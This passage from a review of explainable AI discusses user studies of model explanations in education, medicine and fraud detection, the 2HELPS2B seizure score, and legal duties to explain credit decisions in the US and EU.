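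Swamy and colleagues conclude that people trusted explanations that fitted their existing beliefs. This is consistent with the finding that the data scientists chose between explainers by intuition. However, the study's direct evidence is weak, because the features people had named in advance matched the explanation they later chose in only about 26% of cases.

The decoy was also hard to detect. Even LIME and SHAP sometimes disagreed about a feature's direction, so an educator could not know that a reversed direction was an error. For both online courses in the second comparison, SHAP treated the number of different quiz problems a student attempted as an important negative indicator, while LIME treated it as neutral or positive. The charts also averaged the explanations of 100 students, and many educators asked for more specific information about individuals. The study shows that professional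 experience is a poor test of faithfulness, at least for charts like these.

The educators nevertheless found the results useful. In the last part of the interview, they saw the features whose importance changed most between the two courses, and 18 of the 21 suggested at least one change to a course. Popular ideas included spreading quiz problems more evenly and shortening the videos. Most people also found the comparisons plausible, with average ratings of 4.0 and 3.8 out of 5.

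However, experienced teachers can probably suggest shorter videos without any explanation. The study had no comparison group that received an invented list of features, and nobody tested whether the suggested changes helped students. It shows that explanations can prompt ideas, but wrong explanations could prompt just as many.

### Teachers rate four readable models

Swamy and colleagues asked teachers to compare explanations from four inherently interpretable models: the two versions of InterpretCC, a self-explaining neural network (SENN) and a neural additive model. They recruited 56 teachers online and excluded five who failed practice questions. The explanations were about four students from the digital signal processing course, three of whom had failed it. Teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

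| Criterion | Additive model | SENN | InterpretCC, groups | InterpretCC, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Actionability | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Completeness | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Conciseness | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

The version of InterpretCC that selects individual features did best overall, with a weighted average of 3.78. The other three models averaged between 3.20 and 3.41. Teachers considered usefulness, trustworthiness and actionability the most important criteria, and this version led on all three.

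For the trustworthiness criterion, teachers rated the statement "This explanation lets me judge if I should trust the model." A high rating means they felt able to judge, not that they trusted the model. The researchers withheld the students' actual results and the models' accuracy, so the study can't show whether that feeling was justified.

Both the models and their displays differed. For InterpretCC, teachers saw a few features or one group of features, and how the student's behaviour had changed over four weeks. For the additive model, they saw bars for 15 of the 180 weekly features, without the curves that make such a model readable. For SENN, they saw the importance of all 180 weekly features in each of five concepts. Teachers may have preferred InterpretCC partly because its charts showed what the student had done, and a developer could add such charts to any model's display.

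Part of the text was also misleading, because it left out that InterpretCC's gate reads every feature. Teachers who believed the text would naturally rate the explanation as more complete than it was. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the presentation may have influenced the ratings, and that they had to simplify the explanations from SENN and the additive model considerably.

The study did not include LIME, SHAP or any other post-hoc explainer, and it used only four students from one course, so it cannot show that people trust readable models more than explained black boxes. A direct comparison would have to give teachers both kinds of explanation in the same format and include some wrong predictions. Researchers could then measure how often teachers accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones.

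### When two accurate models disagree

The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* reports interviews with 20 learning scientists, including five pilot interviews, about inconsistent explanations. The participants first rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how important consistency was in three settings. The average rating was 3.66 for a tutor with one student, 4.53 for a teacher with a class of 30, and 4.80 for a principal who sets policy for a whole school.

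The researchers then asked the 15 participants in the main study to imagine teaching a course with more than 100 students. In one version, two human teaching assistants gave their views of a student. In the other, two models did so. Both models had the same design and an accuracy of 96.65%, and the researchers said that the models had the same information as the assistants. Participants considered three students, with growing disagreement between the two sources:

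- Both sources predicted that the student was struggling, for slightly different reasons.
- Both made the same prediction for completely different reasons.
- The sources made different predictions and gave different reasons.

Trust in the models fell as the disagreement grew, while trust in the assistants stayed about the same. Many participants said assistants have a personal connection with students or understand their emotions and motivation. Six said the models lacked a complete picture of the student, even though the researchers had described the information as identical.

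This study concerns two equally accurate models with different reasons for their predictions, as in a Rashomon set, rather than two explainers that disagree about one model. Readable models therefore have the same problem. The thesis shows that this scenario is realistic. It describes five networks trained on the same signal processing data, differing only in their random seed. All were about 98% accurate, but one network's explanations gave no importance to the time students spent on videos in week ten, while another's gave it a score of 0.34.

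It makes sense to trust the models less when their predictions conflict. If one predicts that a student will pass and the other predicts a fail, exactly one is right, so someone who picks a model at random has a 50% chance of being right, however accurate both are in general. The same is true of two teaching assistants who disagree, so leaving trust in them unchanged is harder to justify.

When the predictions agree and only the reasons differ, there is less cause for distrust. Both predictions may be right, because a student can be in trouble for several reasons at once. The teacher's main difficulty is deciding what to do. For the second student, the researchers had made one assistant's reasons easier to act on, and 11 of the 15 participants trusted that assistant, although reasons that are easy to act on may still be false.

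The interviews also show that people can rely on a model they don't trust. Some participants chose to help a student based on a model's reasons, although they had said they didn't trust that model. Measuring their behaviour would have shown reliance where a questionnaire would have shown distrust.

### Students prefer written feedback

A list of feature scores is hard for most students to use. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, therefore used language models to turn the output of three explainers into written advice. The explainers were LIME, CEM and MC-LIME, which looks for the smallest set of LIME's features that would change the prediction. The system works in several steps:

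1. A neural network predicts from five weeks of data whether a student will pass.
2. An explainer scores the features behind that prediction.
3. A language model receives the scores, the student's data and a description of the course, and selects the causes to mention. Its instructions follow a theory from social science. One theory, for example, favours unusual and recent causes that the student can control.
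4. The language model shortens the result into feedback on the goal, the student's progress and what to do next.

The researchers recruited 114 university students online and told them the explanations were about their own performance in three courses. Each time, students chose among three versions of the written feedback and one ordinary explainer display, which also had a short text and a chart. They chose a written version 89.52% of the time.

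Students chose one of the three written versions in about 90% of cases and the ordinary display in about 10%. Choosing at random among the four options would give 75% and 25%, so students clearly liked the ordinary display less, but the 90% figure alone makes their preference look stronger than it was. They also rated one written version, which compared their result with an alternative, 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the ordinary displays.

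Better writing doesn't make the explanation more faithful. The feedback starts from the same scores as the display it replaces, so if LIME and CEM disagree about a student, the language model can write equally convincing advice from either. The language model can also add reasons that the explainer didn't give. For one set of instructions, called "base contrastive", raters found that only 45% to 65% of the texts relied solely on the explainer's results. The rate was above 90% for the other seven sets. The students saw texts from the six sets that had scored best in the experts' checks.

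Students also chose one action to take the following week, such as studying more regularly or attempting more problems. To estimate the effect, the researchers raised the corresponding features in the week-six data and reran a prediction model. Average predicted performance improved by 13.5% with LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 20.7% with MC-LIME.

These are changes in a model's predictions, and nobody measured whether real students learned more. The model was trained on data from past students, and those who studied regularly may also have been more motivated or had more free time. A student who starts studying on a fixed schedule because of the feedback doesn't automatically gain those advantages. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the feedback to a random half of a class and compare the two halves' results at the end of the course.

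## Evidence from medicine, fraud detection and credit

In medicine and fraud detection, researchers have compared professionals' decisions with known answers, and in one study they deliberately made the model wrong. By contrast, the teachers who rated explanations of course models never learned whether the models were right about the students. In credit, lenders must give refused applicants reasons, so explanations also have a legal role.

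### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' laboratory results and chest x-rays, and estimated how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

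Each clinician was asked to diagnose two patients alone and six with a model's advice. For three of the six, the advice came from a sound model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap colouring the parts of the x-ray that most influenced the prediction.

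Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Advice from | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95% interval 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), so the true benefit could be zero. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians with a biased model and a heatmap would have done about four points worse than clinicians with no model.

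According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have alerted clinicians to the model's bias. But a clinician had to notice the colour over the bones, remember that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, and infer that the model's output depended on age. A heatmap shows which regions of an image influenced the output, but doesn't identify the relevant feature within them. The words "low bone density" would probably have been easier to judge than a coloured patch. A concept bottleneck model could supply them, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

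Other studies of medical images have found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it because the surgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

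The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. One of these studies randomly assigned 118 people to different explanations and found that counterfactual images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than LIME did. The participants were not medical experts, and none of those three measures shows whether people make better decisions.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more encouraging result. However, all the advice in that study was correct, so participants could have become more accurate just by following it more often. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Jabbour and colleagues' finding about biased advice.

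### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong place. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from an image network's internal layers. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest x-rays, such as medical tubes or fluid around the lungs. A separate group outlined the same findings, which showed how closely radiologists agree.

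The researchers used two measures:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

hit rate = share of cases in which the heatmap's strongest point lies inside the radiologists' outline

The measures can give different impressions. In one x-ray with fluid around the lungs, the overlap was only 0.078, but the strongest point was in the right place, so it counted as a hit.

All seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but in Saporta and colleagues' preprint (2021), its average overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its average hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small or complicated in shape. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower. For two of the ten findings, though, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines better than the second group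 of radiologists did.

The network recognised medical devices well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's strongest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The heatmap may have highlighted areas the network did not use, or the network may have relied on something that often accompanies such devices, such as signs of severe illness. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the problem lies in the model or the heatmap method.

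A comparison with radiologists measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. A heatmap that correctly showed the biased pneumonia model responding to bone density would score badly on both measures of agreement with radiologists. A hospital can use such a comparison to find cases that need investigation, but it can't tell from a low score whether to replace the explainer or the model.

### A seizure score that doctors can add up

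Medical researchers have also tried replacing the black box. Charlton, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction*, fitted rule lists to the records of 1,018 British patients. More complex models were only slightly more accurate, and the researchers found that the rules agreed with clinical expertise. The rules still need careful reading. About 23% of the patients had received no treatment, some because their tumour was benign and others because it was too advanced, and a rule that mentioned only "no treatment" would group them together.

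The seizure score 2HELPS2B has gone further and is in routine hospital use. After a brain injury, patients can have seizures without any outward sign, and doctors can detect these only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive and requires specialists to read the recordings, so hospitals must decide who needs it and for how long.

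Kingery, in *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, an account from the developers' side at Duke University, describes how the score came about. Neurologists collected dozens of variables from nearly 5,500 patients but could not produce a satisfactory point system with traditional methods. They then turned to Cynthia Rudin and Berk Ustun, whose method RiskSLIM is the subject of *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016). RiskSLIM looks for the score that minimises

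prediction error + λ · number of findings used

where every finding must be worth a whole number of points. The simpler approach is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but rounding can discard useful information. If three findings each have a weight of 0.4, rounding turns all three into zero, although together they add 1.2 to the score.

The whole-number requirement makes the search harder, so RiskSLIM combines cutting planes with branch and bound. Cutting planes approximate the curved error function with flat surfaces that touch it from below, which makes it easier to calculate how low the error could go. Branch and bound discards groups of point values at once, much as CORELS discards rule lists.

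Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, list the points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second (with one exception) | 1 |
| Occasional discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| Any of three specified repeating patterns | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
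| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief bursts that may themselves be seizures | 2 |

The maximum is seven points. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, a reference page for clinicians, gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5% for no points, 12% for one, 27% for two and 50% for three. These figures fit the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

A patient with earlier seizures and one of the specified patterns has two points and a risk of 27%. If the EEG also shows the brief bursts, the total rises to four and the formula gives 73%. A doctor can see which finding caused the increase.

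A specialist still has to recognise the patterns in the EEG, which avoids the leakage problem of concept bottleneck models. But two specialists may read the same recording differently and so arrive at different scores.

The developers tested the score on about 2,000 new cases, and Kingery reports that it worked well. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* used patient records from six medical centres between 2012 and 2019 to recommend how long EEG monitoring should last. Keeping the risk of missing a seizure below 5% takes one hour of monitoring for patients with no points, 12 hours for those with one point, and at least 24 hours for those with two or more.

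### What happened when hospitals used it

Kingery reports that after a year of use at the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%. That would allow the same equipment to monitor almost three times as many patients. Kingery also reports a saving of $6.1 million. Kingery does not describe a comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could account for part of the reduction.

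Valaparla and colleagues found a smaller effect at three hospital campuses in Texas. From January 2025, EEG specialists included the score and a recommended monitoring time in their reports. The researchers compared 51 patients from the previous two months with 101 from the next four. None had seizures during monitoring. They report that monitoring time fell by 22.5%. This figure matches the drop from December, the earlier month with the longer monitoring time, to February, the later month with the shortest. Comparing patients with the same scores, and weighting by how common each score was in the later group, gives a reduction of about 19%.

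Doctors often didn't follow the recommendations:

| Score | Recommended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours |

Patients with no points had an average of more than 16 hours of monitoring, although one hour was supposed to be enough. Some doctors may have had good reasons to monitor for longer. Valaparla and colleagues observed that many of the longest recordings were of patients who had had a cardiac arrest, where doctors may use the EEG to estimate the chance of recovery. Still, people did not rely on the score just because it was simple enough to calculate by hand.

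None of the 101 low-scoring patients had a seizure during monitoring, and all 18 patients who did had scores above two. This seems to support the score, but by the published risks, about 17 of the 101 should have had a seizure within 72 hours. Many of the 101 were on general wards and may have been at lower risk than the patients behind the published figures. Some may also have had undetected seizures after monitoring stopped. Valaparla and colleagues checked the records for visible seizures but acknowledge that they can't rule out ones that only an EEG would show. With so few patients, the study is weak evidence that shorter monitoring is safe.

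None of these hospital results shows how much the score's readability helped. In Texas, the specialists also received training and reminders. In *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, a before-and-after study of 235 patients, the score came with a daily conversation between the intensive care doctor and the EEG specialist. Monitoring time fell significantly for low-risk patients, but the conversation alone might have caused this. A black box with equally good predictions and the same recommended monitoring times might also have worked.

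Researchers could test the effect of readability by giving every hospital the same risk estimates and recommendations but showing the individual points at only a random half of them. They should include some wrong scores, as Jabbour and colleagues did with their model, so that doctors have a chance to find mistakes, such as a point for earlier seizures in a patient who has never had one. Without such a test, the main evidence for the score is that it predicts well, needs no special software and is practical enough for hospitals to adopt.

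### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

A fraud analyst may have less than a minute to accept or decline a suspicious payment to an online shop. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help with this task. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which develops fraud detection software. The study used a deployed model, real transactions and three professional analysts who knew the system.

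The analysts first saw only the transaction data, such as the delivery address and the time since the last purchase. Next, they also saw the model's risk score. In the last stage, they saw the score and an explanation that listed six features, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter works on models made of decision trees. It follows a case down each tree, records how the average prediction changes at every split, and attributes each change to the feature used for that split.

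Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so an analyst who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Share of frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |
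| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |

The analysts were most accurate without the model. Seeing its score made them about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. This may be because the company sends analysts only the cases where the model is uncertain. A score near the middle gives them little information, but it may still influence their decisions.

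The analysts were 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but less accurate with every explainer than with the data alone. A company that looked only at the first comparison would conclude that the explanations helped. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers planned the last stage to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

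The analysts always worked with the data alone first and with explanations last, so practice may have made them faster. They also saw different transactions in each stage. The drop in accuracy when they had the score is harder to attribute to practice, which normally improves performance, but tiredness or more difficult cases could have contributed. The drop had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the 10% level the researchers used but not at the more usual 5% level.

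The three explainers often selected different features for the same transactions. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their six features (about 3.2), LIME and SHAP 41.0% (about 2.5), and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5% (about 1.4). Two random lists of six from the model's 111 features would share about 0.3, so the explainers agreed more than by chance. Still, an analyst who switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter would usually see at least four new features.

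LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of them. TreeInterpreter's explanations used 107 features, and the most common one appeared in 45.3%. The analysts were less likely to agree that LIME helped them decide quickly, perhaps because its explanations were so similar.

Yet the three analysts agreed with each other most when they used LIME. They reached the same decision in about 85% of comparisons on shared transactions, compared with 77% when they had only the data. However, they were no more accurate with LIME than with SHAP. If LIME showed the same few features each time, it may have encouraged all three to apply the same simple rule. The number of shared transactions was also small.

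### The legal duty to give reasons

A fraud analyst can ignore an unhelpful explanation and look at the transaction data, but a refused borrower may receive only the lender's reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can request them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

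This duty is in force, and it makes no exception for models too complicated for the lender to understand. The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

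The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy.

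The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

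Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right can apply when a human makes the final decision. The decision must rely on certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from that entry, so a customer whose payment Feedzai's model flagged could not use the credit entry to claim an explanation.

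The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amendment took effect that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For credit scoring, the duties are postponed until December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so credit applicants may not be able to rely on it before then. The right that the court interpreted in 2025 remains in force for automated decisions.

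### How the choice of explainer can change the reasons

Suppose a lender uses a black-box model and takes the reasons in its letters to applicants from an explainer. If the model penalises heavy debt but the penalty no longer grows at the applicant's level, LIME may leave debt out when it tests only small changes to the inputs, while SHAP lists it first. The reasons in the applicant's letter would then depend on which explainer the lender used.

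If explainers overlap as little on a lender's model as they did on the fraud model, this would happen often, and the lender would have some freedom to choose the less embarrassing letter. An applicant who sees only one letter cannot discover that the lender had a choice.

A readable model removes much of the problem, because anyone with access to it can look up which factors it scored and how many points each was worth. But the lender still has to decide which low scores were the principal reasons, and the official commentary allows more than one method. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants.

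In this invented scorecard, more points are better, the pass mark is 100 and the lender gives two reasons:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 26 | 36 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 27 | 22 |
| Income | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 70 | 101 | 107 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant is furthest behind on credit history (14 points) and existing debt (12). Compared with all applicants, the applicant is furthest behind on payment record (16) and credit history (13). Both letters would mention credit history, but the first would add debt and the second would add payment record, although both come from the same readable scorecard and use an accepted method.

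For a scorecard that adds up points, these gaps equal the Shapley values with each group as the baseline, apart from the sign. Replacing a black box with a scorecard therefore still leaves a baseline to choose, but a regulator can check the result by repeating the subtraction, without having to decide whether an explainer described the model correctly.

The lender could also send the applicant the scorecard with the applicant's points marked on it. If each factor is worth up to 40 points, the applicant could see that a long credit history alone would supply the missing 30 points but would take years to build. Paying off debt would add at most 25, so the applicant would also have to improve another factor, such as the payment record. This would give the applicant the kind of information the EU court described, and the lender would not have to pick two reasons out of four.

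Such a letter is practical only for a short scorecard, and it can't justify the lender's choice of that scorecard over other models in the Rashomon set.
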